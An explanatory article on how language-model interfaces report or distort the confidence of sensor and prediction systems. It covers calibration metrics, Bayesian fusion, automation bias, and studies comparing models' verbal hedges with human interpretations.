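# How Natural-Language Interfaces Change What Users Believe About Sensor and Model Confidence

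## From a detection score to a sentence: what can be lost and how it is measured

A natural-language interface lets people question a machine and read its results in ordinary sentences. The machine may be a radar that detects aircraft, a program that merges readings from several sensors, a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk, or a search engine. These upstream systems often attach a probability or score to each result, and that number may be the only sign of how far to trust the result. Developers now add a language layer on top of these systems, using large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write more of it) to turn the results into prose.

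Prose is easier to read than a table of scores, but the language layer can drop a score or change its meaning. A fluent sentence also looks much the same whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. It is therefore worth measuring both whether the sentences convey the uncertainty of the results they report and what readers believe and do after reading them.

### From score to decision

Upstream confidence is the probability or score that the upstream system attaches to its result. For example, *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) lists 973 detections from a robot system with a camera, with a mean confidence of 0.870 for persons and 0.613 for cabinets. These numbers measure the detector's confidence in its labels, not danger. A rule that kept a wider margin around low-confidence objects would have left the least room around people, who stood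 closest to the robots.

Engineers can also misread such numbers before anyone puts them into words. In *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a design for a drone-detection system, the program that combined the detectors treated each detector's confidence in its own label as confidence that a drone was present. On background noise, all three detectors confidently returned "no drone", and the program turned that confidence into a threat score of 0.68. The developers fixed the defect by adding a separate probability that a drone was present.

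Expressed confidence is the certainty a text conveys, either through its wording or through an explicit statement in numbers or words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) contrasts "is", which conveys certainty, with "might", which conveys doubt. "Might" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. When the language model itself is the source of the answer, its internal confidence takes the place of the upstream score. Researchers measure internal confidence from the probabilities the model gives to its next words, or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. If the model adds "80%" or "fairly sure" to its own answer, that is verbalized confidence.

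Perceived confidence is the probability a reader gives to a statement being correct after reading the text. Readers interpret a hedge as a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's hedged answer seemed to convey. The average English interval was 23 percentage points wide, and Japanese speakers read strongly worded answers as less certain than speakers of the other languages did. The study measured how sure the model seemed to readers, but not whether they agreed with its answer.

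The chain ends in a decision, which usually involves a threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes detectors that raise an alarm when an image's score reaches a set level. One image without fire or smoke scored 0.80, while some images with fire or smoke scored 0.00, so no threshold could classify all of these images correctly. A person who reads a sentence and decides whether to act also applies a threshold, though an unwritten one.

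### One drone, two probabilities

Suppose that one in ten of the objects picked up by a site's sensors is a drone and the rest are birds. The prior probability of a drone is then 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. The radar returns a reading that is four times as probable from a drone as from a bird. This factor, 4, is the likelihood ratio of the radar evidence. The camera returns a result with a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the odds by each ratio:

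$$\frac{1}{9}\times 4 = \frac{4}{9}\;\;(\text{probability } 0.31), \qquad \frac{4}{9}\times 3 = \frac{12}{9}\;\;(\text{probability } 0.57)$$

Multiplying by the camera's likelihood ratio of 3 is valid only if the two sensors err independently, meaning that once you know what the object is, the radar reading doesn't help you predict the camera result. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) attaches this condition to the rule and warns that fusing correlated readings as if they were independent produces overconfident results. Readings can be correlated because the sensors share a clock, a mounting, a vibration or a piece of software. If the camera software simply copies the radar's label for that patch of sky, the camera is certain to agree with the radar, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.31.

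"A drone is approaching" reads the same whether the probability of a drone is 0.57 or 0.31, although at 0.31 the object is more than twice as likely to be a bird as a drone. An operator who sends out a patrol whenever the probability passes one half should send it at 0.57 and wait at 0.31, but can't tell from the sentence which to do. "Radar and camera both indicate a drone" may be worse, since a reader will probably take the two named sensors as independent evidence.

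Even a more careful language model could not work out from the scores alone which state it was in. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two identical predictions may come from one camera image processed twice or from two separate images, and that no method that receives only the numbers can tell these cases apart. The upstream system has to pass on a record of where each reading came from.

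Most real sensors fall somewhere between full independence and plain copying. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) studied an artificial world in which every report is right 65% of the time. They calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide as the correlation between the reports' errors varies. With no correlation, the three count as three independent reports. They count as 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one at 1. Someone who starts from even odds would therefore reach a probability of 0.87, 0.74, 0.69 or 0.65, respectively. Counting each source once, a common remedy, is exact only when the later reports are pure copies; otherwise it discards evidence. In the drone example, a ratio of 1.5 might be appropriate for a partly dependent camera, which gives a probability of 0.40.

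Often nobody knows the correlation. For such cases, Gammelli and colleagues describe covariance intersection, a conservative method that avoids overstating certainty but loses some precision.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

It takes many alerts with known outcomes to tell whether their stated confidence was right. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the alerts it marks 80% are real. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct results from incorrect ones, whatever its average level. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for identifying the errors.

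The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural networks and credited to work from 2015. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin the analyst compares the average confidence with the share of predictions that were correct, and then averages the gaps:

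$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here M is the number of bins, n the number of predictions, |B_m| the number of predictions in bin m, acc the share of those predictions that are correct and conf their average confidence. The weight |B_m|/n makes each bin count in proportion to the number of predictions in it. The average can still be low when one bin is badly calibrated, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that risk-averse users also look at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between acc and conf in any bin.

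For discrimination, analysts often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct result has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between each probability p and its outcome o, where o is 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it did not:

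$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better.

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. A detector issues 100 drone alerts, of which 67 are real. It gives 60 alerts a score of 0.90, and 45 of those are real. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.60, and 22 of those are real.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 alerts | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
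| The detector's own scores, 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.226 |
| Scores corrected to the true rates, 0.75 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.212 |
| 0.67 for every alert | 0 | 0.50 | 0.221 |

The bottom row shows roughly what happens when a language layer writes "probably a drone" for every alert. Its ECE and Brier score are both better than the detector's, so a study that measured only calibration would record an improvement, even though the reader can no longer tell which alerts are more likely to be correct.

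When a model discriminates weakly between correct and wrong answers, withholding its low-confidence answers also removes many correct ones, even if the model is well calibrated. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the errors to 5% this way meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

Hedges complicate the calculation because a word like "probably" does not belong in any single bin. Terranova and colleagues use readers' intervals to represent each hedge as a spread of probabilities, then count a share of it in every bin it covers.

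Likelihood is how probable an event is, and uncertainty is how loosely that probability is known. (The likelihood ratio in the drone example is a different term, for the strength of a piece of evidence.) *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) varies the two separately in simulated predictions. The peak of the predictions represents the likelihood, and a hypothetical sample size sets how tightly they cluster around it. With a peak of 0.55, about 95% of the predictions fall between 0.41 and 0.68 when the sample size is 50, and between 0.52 and 0.58 when it is 950. "About as likely as not" suits both cases, so a reader needs a further phrase, such as "somewhat uncertain", to tell them apart. In the drone example, the operator does not know whether the camera copied the radar, so the likelihood lies somewhere between 0.31 and 0.57, and the width of that range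 is the uncertainty.

### Acting on a wrong alert, missing a silent one

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, or to miss what the system does not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output, as when an operator sends a patrol after a bird that the system labeled a drone. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a drone passes unnoticed because the screen was empty and the operator stopped watching the sky. Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong.

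Experimenters count the two errors separately. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, counted the prescribing mistakes that medical students missed and the false alerts that they accepted. A sentence could encourage each error in a different way. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation makes people try less hard to find another interpretation and can hide the underlying uncertainty. That would produce commission errors. This mechanism is plausible, but only an experiment on readers can show how strong it is.

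Omission errors come more from sentences like "No drones in the area", which reads as if the detector had established that nothing is there, when it has only found nothing. The usual measures do not catch this. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for an environmental survey robot, points out that a Brier score computed on reported detections cannot account for objects the detector never reported. An interface can therefore be well calibrated on the alerts it issues and still leave its users unaware of the fires that scored 0.00.

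### Five questions for any case

The same questions apply to a laboratory test, a hospital trial and an incident in the field:

1. Was uncertainty present upstream? If the upstream system returned a bare label, the language layer had no uncertainty to lose.
2. Did the text carry it, as a number, a hedge or a note on where the evidence came from?
3. Did readers' beliefs track it, so that they were surer of the stronger results than of the weaker ones?
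4. Did decisions change?
5. Was the same content also shown without the language layer, so that the effect can be put down to language?

Reporting a score accurately does not guarantee that readers will understand it, and a change in their beliefs does not always change their decisions. A text can correctly report a score of 57%, and a reader can still take it for near certainty. A reader's belief can fall from 0.90 to 0.70 without changing any decision if the reader would act on anything above 0.50.

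The comparison without the language layer is the hardest condition to satisfy. A trial that gives a chatbot to one group and nothing to another measures the effect of having advice, because the chatbot group receives facts as well as sentences, and the facts alone may change what they believe. To isolate the effect of the language, the experimenter has to give the other group the same facts in another form, such as a display of the radar score, the camera score and the combined 0.57.

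When an experiment compares a numerical display with a sentence, it is not obvious what counts as giving readers the same information. "Probably a drone" has no exact numerical equivalent, because readers' interpretations of "probably" span a wide range of probabilities. The experimenter can write "57%" into the sentence, but the sentence may then no longer resemble the interface people actually use. A sentence also imposes an order on information that a display shows all at once, and leaves some of it out. In a conversation, users can ask for more, so two users of the same system may read different content. Because a person cannot see the same alert fresh twice, the experiment needs separate groups of readers or many matched cases.

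The cleanest designs so far avoid the last difficulty by using no human readers. Shao and colleagues gave language models the same reports under different presentations and instructions, and compared each model with itself across these conditions. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated their test with the statistics already calculated, so the models only had to choose the words, and calibration was still poor. This shows a fault in the wording step, but not how a reader would have interpreted the words.

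Studies with people often compare one wording with another. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) matched the style of an explanation to the model's confidence, and readers' confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy. A comparison between wordings cannot show whether the confidence score alone would have brought readers closer still.

After an incident outside the laboratory, investigators may recover the text, the upstream record and the decision. From these they can establish that a caveat was lost, but not that someone looking at the raw scores would have decided differently, because no one made the same decision from the raw scores for comparison.

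## A language model describes another model's prediction

The cleanest way to test a language layer is to simulate the upstream prediction, because the experimenter then knows exactly what likelihood and uncertainty the layer should describe. In July 2026 Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did this with nine language models. They gave each model simulated numbers from a prediction system and asked it to choose one phrase for the likelihood of an event and another for the uncertainty of the prediction. Most models usually chose the same phrases when given the same numbers again. But the phrases often didn't match the numbers, and the mismatch was worse for uncertainty than for likelihood.

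### One hundred predictions with known properties

Some prediction systems run the same case many times, with small random changes inside the network, and return a list of slightly different probabilities. If the values lie close together, the estimate is firm. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues imitated such lists by drawing 100 values from a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on the peak, or mode, m (the likelihood) and the hypothetical sample size k, which works roughly as if the prediction rested on k earlier cases. The usual parameters of the distribution, α and β, follow from these:

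$$\alpha = m(k-2)+1, \qquad \beta = (1-m)(k-2)+1$$

The two always add up to k. At k = 2 both equal 1 and the curve is flat, so every probability is equally plausible.

With a mode of 0.75 and k = 50, α is 0.75 × 48 + 1 = 37, β is 13, and the values have a standard deviation of about 0.06. With the same mode and k = 950, α is 712, β is 238, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.014. Both predictions should get the same likelihood phrase, such as "likely", but the first should get an uncertainty phrase that expresses less certainty because its values are more than four times as spread out.

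The full grid had ten modes (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) and ten values of k (50, 150 and so on up to 950), giving 100 predictions. The prompts presented them in six contexts: a catastrophic flood, a patient's cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a drug, a bet, a restaurant recommendation and a sighting of the northern lights. For each prediction, the model had to pick from seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and seven uncertainty phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The experimenters repeated each prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words), for a total of 60,000 prompts per model.

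### Consistency and calibration by model

The consistency score is the share of matching pairs among the ten repetitions of a prompt. Ten answers form 45 pairs. If nine answers are "likely" and one is "very likely", 36 pairs match and the score is 0.80.

The calibration score measures something narrower than calibration as defined earlier. The simulated floods never happen or fail to happen, so there are no outcomes to compare with the phrases. Instead the score measures order. It takes every pair of predictions to which the model gave different likelihood phrases and awards one point if the stronger phrase went to the higher mode, half a point if the modes were equal, and nothing if the order was wrong. It then applies a penalty for unused phrases:

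$$\text{calibration score} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log g}{\log 7}$$

Here J is the number of points, J_max is the number a perfect ordering would earn, and g is how many of the seven phrases the model used. For uncertainty phrases, k replaces the mode. When a model uses only two phrases, the first fraction is the AUROC between the two groups, so the score is closer to a measure of discrimination.

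| Model | Likelihood calibration | Uncertainty calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
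| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4, a large commercial model from OpenAI, gave each mode one fixed likelihood phrase and moved up the list of phrases as the mode rose, even though it saw only the raw values. Most of the six small models, which have four to eight billion parameters, did much worse. High consistency did not indicate good wording, since a model that always answered "likely" would be perfectly consistent but score zero for calibration. DeepSeek R1 7B repeated its likelihood phrase in 96% of pairs but scored 0.18 for calibration.

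No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. All used only moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", however widely the values were spread. Changing the context shifted the scores of most models, but not those of GPT-5.4. Neither the stakes nor the number of people affected had a systematic effect. Higher temperatures made most models less consistent but slightly better calibrated. Part of the improvement in calibration probably comes from the penalty, since choosing more randomly brings in phrases the model would otherwise leave out.

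A model could get the order right and still use words that are too strong, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the likelihood phrases with published numerical ranges. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 0.08 on average, while most of the others were off by between 0.24 and 0.41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 by only 0.01.

No model improved when the prompt stated m and k, so the experimenters blamed the wording step rather than the arithmetic. Several small models got slightly worse, though their scores varied less across contexts. The wording explanation is convincing for likelihood, because a model given "0.75" has nothing left to calculate, but less so for uncertainty. The sample prompt contains a single prediction, so nothing in it shows that 50 is the lowest k in the grid, and a forecast based on 50 cases isn't obviously "highly uncertain".

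### How much of the low uncertainty score comes from the test

By the formula above, a model that picked among all seven phrases at random would score about 0.50, higher than any model in the uncertainty column. A model that used only two phrases, in perfect order, would score 0.36. GPT-5.4's 0.37 could therefore come from a few phrases in good order or from more phrases in poor order, so the score alone is not evidence that the model's uncertainty phrases were worse than random.

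The grid also contained only narrow distributions, which gave the models little reason to use the whole list of phrases. Even the widest had a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.29 for a flat distribution. A careful forecaster might call all of these predictions at least "somewhat certain". A forecaster who used only the three phrases on the certain side, in perfect order, would score 0.56. The narrow grid therefore explains only part of the low scores.

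Another problem is that a prediction's spread depends on its mode as well as on k. A prediction with a mode of 0.05 and k = 50 has a standard deviation of 0.035, while one with a mode of 0.55 and k = 150 has a standard deviation of 0.040. A model that called the first prediction more certain would be right about the spread, but would lose points because that prediction has the lower k. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same answers against the variance instead of k, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

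Even the higher scores are ambiguous because of the prompts' wording. The sample prompt is about uncertainty in the predicted risk, but the ten alternative instructions are about how uncertain "the event" is, or something similar. An event with a probability of 0.55 is nearly as uncertain as possible, even if that probability is known precisely. For a given k, the variance is also largest near the middle of the scale. A model that rated the uncertainty of the event would therefore gain points under the variance scoring without using the spread.

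*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) quotes the official scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reserves "virtually certain" for probabilities above 99% and "exceptionally unlikely" for those below 1%. No mode in the grid is that extreme, so a model that followed the scale exactly would use only five of the seven phrases and get a likelihood score of 0.83, well below GPT-5.4's 0.96. The scores also depend on the list of phrases. With five phrases instead of seven, GPT-5.4's likelihood score fell to 0.79 and no model's uncertainty score exceeded 0.24.

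The main result for likelihood holds despite these objections, because the comparison with published ranges does not depend on the penalty. GPT-5.4 also seems to improve on GPT-4. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 lists of 20 measurements, such as heights, and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall in a certain range. GPT-4 beat random choice on every measure, but it often kept the same phrase as the probability rose. The two tasks differ too much to compare scores directly, but GPT-5.4 showed the orderly steps that GPT-4 lacked.

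A fixed list of phrases makes models comparable, but deployed systems write freely and can add a reason, mention the alternative or leave out the uncertainty. The test was also entirely in English, and readers of different languages interpret the same hedge differently. Most importantly, the experiment didn't test the phrases on readers. It answers the first two of the five questions for any case by showing that uncertainty was present upstream and that the text conveyed it poorly. What readers would have believed depends on the numbers they attach to the phrases.

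### From phrase to number and back

Two other studies from 2026 compare models with people on this point. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 phrases, ten times per phrase, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026). The models included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and several small open models. The researchers compared the answers with average human interpretations from a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies.

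The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do, and they agreed with people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". On the other phrases they tended to give higher numbers. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96, so the models were roughly 5 points higher per word. The same calculation gives a difference of about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The upward shift may be larger for negative words, but the evidence for that was weak. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not remove the shift.

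"Possible" produced the largest gap, with a mean of about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, put patients' questions to four chatbots and found a gap in the other direction, with a mean of 30% for "possible" against 43% in human studies. The individual chatbots ranged from 14% to 56%. Because the gap depends heavily on the models and the setting, a designer can't correct for "possible" by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

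Petridis and colleagues infer that readers will underestimate the probabilities a model expresses in words. If a model writes "unlikely" for an event to which it assigns a 25% probability, and readers take the word to mean 20%, they will worry too little about a side effect and be too pessimistic about a recovery. This inference assumes that a model that interprets "unlikely" as 25% also writes "unlikely" when it assigns a probability of 25%. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how models put probabilities into words and found the opposite tendency, towards phrases that overstate the likelihood. The two studies used different models and reference scales, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that how a model interprets a phrase is not a reliable guide to how it uses that phrase.

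Petridis and colleagues also tested how consistently models convert numbers to phrases and back. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the phrase meant. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some error is unavoidable when a few phrases cover the whole scale. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers, so its average error had to be at least 2.8 points.

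Small models did far worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points. GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B, Llama3 8B and Qwen 14B were off by 26 to 28 points, whereas a model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average. The largest models can therefore turn a number into a phrase and back with little change, while some of the smallest recover almost nothing of the original number. A small round-trip error shows only that a model is consistent with itself, and it can still use a phrase differently from its readers.

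A second study seems to find a much larger gap in the opposite direction. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions and compared them with values for GPT-4o. People put "very likely" at 0.85 and "likely" at 0.66, while the values for GPT-4o were 0.36 and 0.00.

Nobody asked GPT-4o what these phrases mean, though. The researchers had it answer questions with hedges in the answers, and then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which answers were correct. A value of 0.00 for "likely" therefore indicates that answers containing the word tended to be wrong on that set of science questions. The values also change with the subject. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" has a value of 0.76 on the science questions and 0.003 on medical ones. In the GPT-4o list, "very likely" shares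 a value of exactly 0.355 with seven other expressions, among them "because" and "typically", which suggests that the fit had little data on each. (The researchers trained on 300 questions from each set.)

The fitted values can still help spot errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human table predicted GPT-4o's errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41, and the fitted values raised this to about 0.60. But they describe how a model hedges its own answers, so they are not evidence that GPT-4o would read or write "likely" as 0% when reporting a flood forecast.

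### Printing the number beside the phrase

A designer who has the upstream probability doesn't need a language model to choose the phrase. Simple code can look it up in a fixed table like the one in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which takes its phrases from a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions. The code would always give the same phrase for the same probability and rank the phrases correctly from less to more likely. The consistency and calibration scores measure only these two properties, so readers could still disagree about what a phrase means even if the code scored well.

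Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers are printed beside them. Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by words such as "likely". Readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average with words alone, and by 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. Offering the same ranges through a link or a pop-up raised the overlap only to about 40%, and roughly half of the readers never opened them.

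This measure penalized readers whose interpretation was narrower than the official range. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75%, inside the official 55–80%, scored only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalyzed the data without that penalty and got 51% for words alone and 82% with the range in brackets. The 82% is less impressive than it may look, because those readers could see the correct range. Neither analysis tested whether anyone made better decisions.

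*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which people who read only words estimated the risks as higher, and less accurately, than people who read words with numbers. The difference was greatest for rare side effects. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, cites evidence that interpretations vary less when the number comes before the phrase. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, most participants in 10 of the 12 samples asked about their preference preferred numbers, alone or with words.

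The interface should show the prediction's numerical probability from the start, because users who ask for it may not get it. When Jackson and colleagues asked chatbots in March 2025 what medical probability words meant, without insisting on a figure, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. Chatbots were more likely to leave out the number when the question was worded anxiously. The report should also include the number if another language model will read it. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models assign different probabilities to the same hedge depending on whether the statement it accompanies is true, and that they are more prone to this than people.

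A printed range can replace uncertainty phrases, which are the weakest part of the wording. For the two predictions with a mode of 0.75, the display could read "75% (61% to 85%), likely" when k is 50, and "75% (72% to 78%), likely" when k is 950. The ranges contain the middle 95% of each distribution, and they are only as trustworthy as the upstream system that produced the distributions. If an operator acts on anything above 70%, about a quarter of the first distribution falls below that threshold, while almost none of the second does. The first range therefore gives the operator a reason to wait for another reading that "likely" alone would not have shown.

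## The confidence a language model states about its own answer

When a chatbot answers a question from what it learned in training, no detector or forecasting system supplies a probability that the designer could show. The only confidence available is the model's own, which it gives as a percentage or a hedge when a user asks, "How sure are you?"

Researchers have studied models' stated confidence since 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state how sure it was of its answers. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated scores were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their words. In 2024 Xiong and colleagues found that the stated scores were still too high. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues counted 53 papers on the subject and measured calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models.

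In November 2026, Terranova and colleagues measured internal, verbalized and perceived confidence together. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

### Four measures of one model's confidence

Suppose a question has four options, A to D. The first measure uses token probabilities, which the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the model gives A 0.60, B 0.20, C 0.05 and D 0.03, the researchers divide A's probability by the total for the four letters, 0.88, and get a confidence of 0.68 in A. For the second measure, they ask the same question ten times. If the model picks A seven times, its confidence in A is 0.7. Both numbers measure internal confidence, and ordinary users don't see them.

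The other two measures are verbalized, meaning that the model states its confidence along with its answer. It gives either a percentage, such as "73%", or a hedge, as in "possibly c". The hedge's numerical value comes from the intervals that readers assign to it.

### Turning readers' intervals into curves

OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5 mini wrote answers at four levels of confidence in each language. The researchers picked 80 answers per language, 560 in all, and recruited ten native speakers of each language to read them. For each answer, the readers used sliders to mark the two ends of their interval.

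Readers failed the attention check if they put the lower slider below 40% for a very confident answer or the upper one above 60% for a very doubtful one. All ten readers passed in English, French, German and Italian, but only nine passed in Japanese, eight in Chinese and seven in Hindi. Some of the excluded readers may have been careless. Others may have interpreted the hedges differently, and excluding these readers makes interpretations look more alike than they are.

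To combine the intervals for one expression, Terranova and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution, the same family of curves that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used to simulate predictions. They chose the α and β that maximize

$$\sum_i \log\bigl[F(u_i)-F(l_i)\bigr]$$

where l and u are the ends of reader i's interval and F(x) is the share of the curve lying below x. The bracket is therefore the share of the curve inside that reader's interval. Say one reader places "I am quite sure" between 0.60 and 0.90, and another between 0.50 and 0.70. A curve with α = 9 and β = 3 has 79% of its area in the first interval and 28% in the second.

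A very narrow spike at 0.65 would lie entirely inside both intervals and get the best possible score. The same happens whenever all the readers' intervals overlap, so the formula favors curves that are too narrow. The readers' raw intervals are better evidence of how vague a hedge is.

The average interval ran from 47% to 69% in Italian and from 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi readers gave the most doubtful answers higher values than readers of the other five languages did. With only seven to ten readers per language, one or two unusual readers could noticeably shift an average. GPT-5 mini also wrote separate answers for each language, so its most doubtful Italian phrases may have expressed more confidence than its German ones. Either way, designers can't take a table of hedges that works in English and translate it word for word.

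Readers of the same language also disagreed with each other. Their intervals fell into two separate groups for a quarter of the Japanese expressions and about 1% of the Chinese ones. Some of the Japanese expressions that split readers were double hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a", which some readers placed near zero and others at low to moderate confidence.

### How well each measure matched accuracy

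The researchers scored each hedge from the 23 models by matching it to the most similar expressions that people had rated, and nobody read the models' own answers.

On the multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the best calibration and the best discrimination. Repeated sampling came second overall, and stated percentages had the worst calibration. The stated percentages clustered on multiples of five, and some were implausibly low, below the 25% accuracy of blind guessing among four options. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities rose from 0.11 when the model gave only a letter to 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and showed examples.

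When five mid-sized models answered in their own words instead of choosing from options, their hedges were slightly better calibrated than their token probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.49 against 0.54. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token, so its probability measures confidence in the answer. The probability of a full sentence is averaged over all its tokens, including many filler words, so it mostly measures how predictable the wording is.

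In this small free-text test, the models were right about a quarter of the time, and neither measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance (both had an AUROC of about 0.56). The test matters more for interfaces than the larger multiple-choice one because chatbots answer in free text, but it left out repeated sampling.

The ranking on multiple-choice questions also conflicts with the 2023 finding that stated scores beat token probabilities. There may be no ranking that holds in general. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that none of 24 methods that need only a model's outputs was best in every setting. Methods that compare several candidate answers generally did well. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned communication style.

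### Why stated confidence departs from internal confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) present strong evidence that models have a usable internal signal to report, so the lack of one is probably not the explanation. They gave GPT-4o four-option factual questions and corrected its token probabilities, which were far too extreme, by dividing the underlying scores by 4.1. With two options, that correction would turn 99% into 75%. The corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

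The experimenters then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the difficulty of the question did. In another model, Gemma 3 27B, they strengthened or weakened the pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence, which moved the share of questions it declined between 7% and 66.5%. The internal signal therefore affects whether the model declines. But when the models rated their confidence in words, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did.

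Training probably causes part of the gap. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised accuracy on four-option questions by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by 0.13. Putting the questions in chat format raised the ECE by another 0.03.

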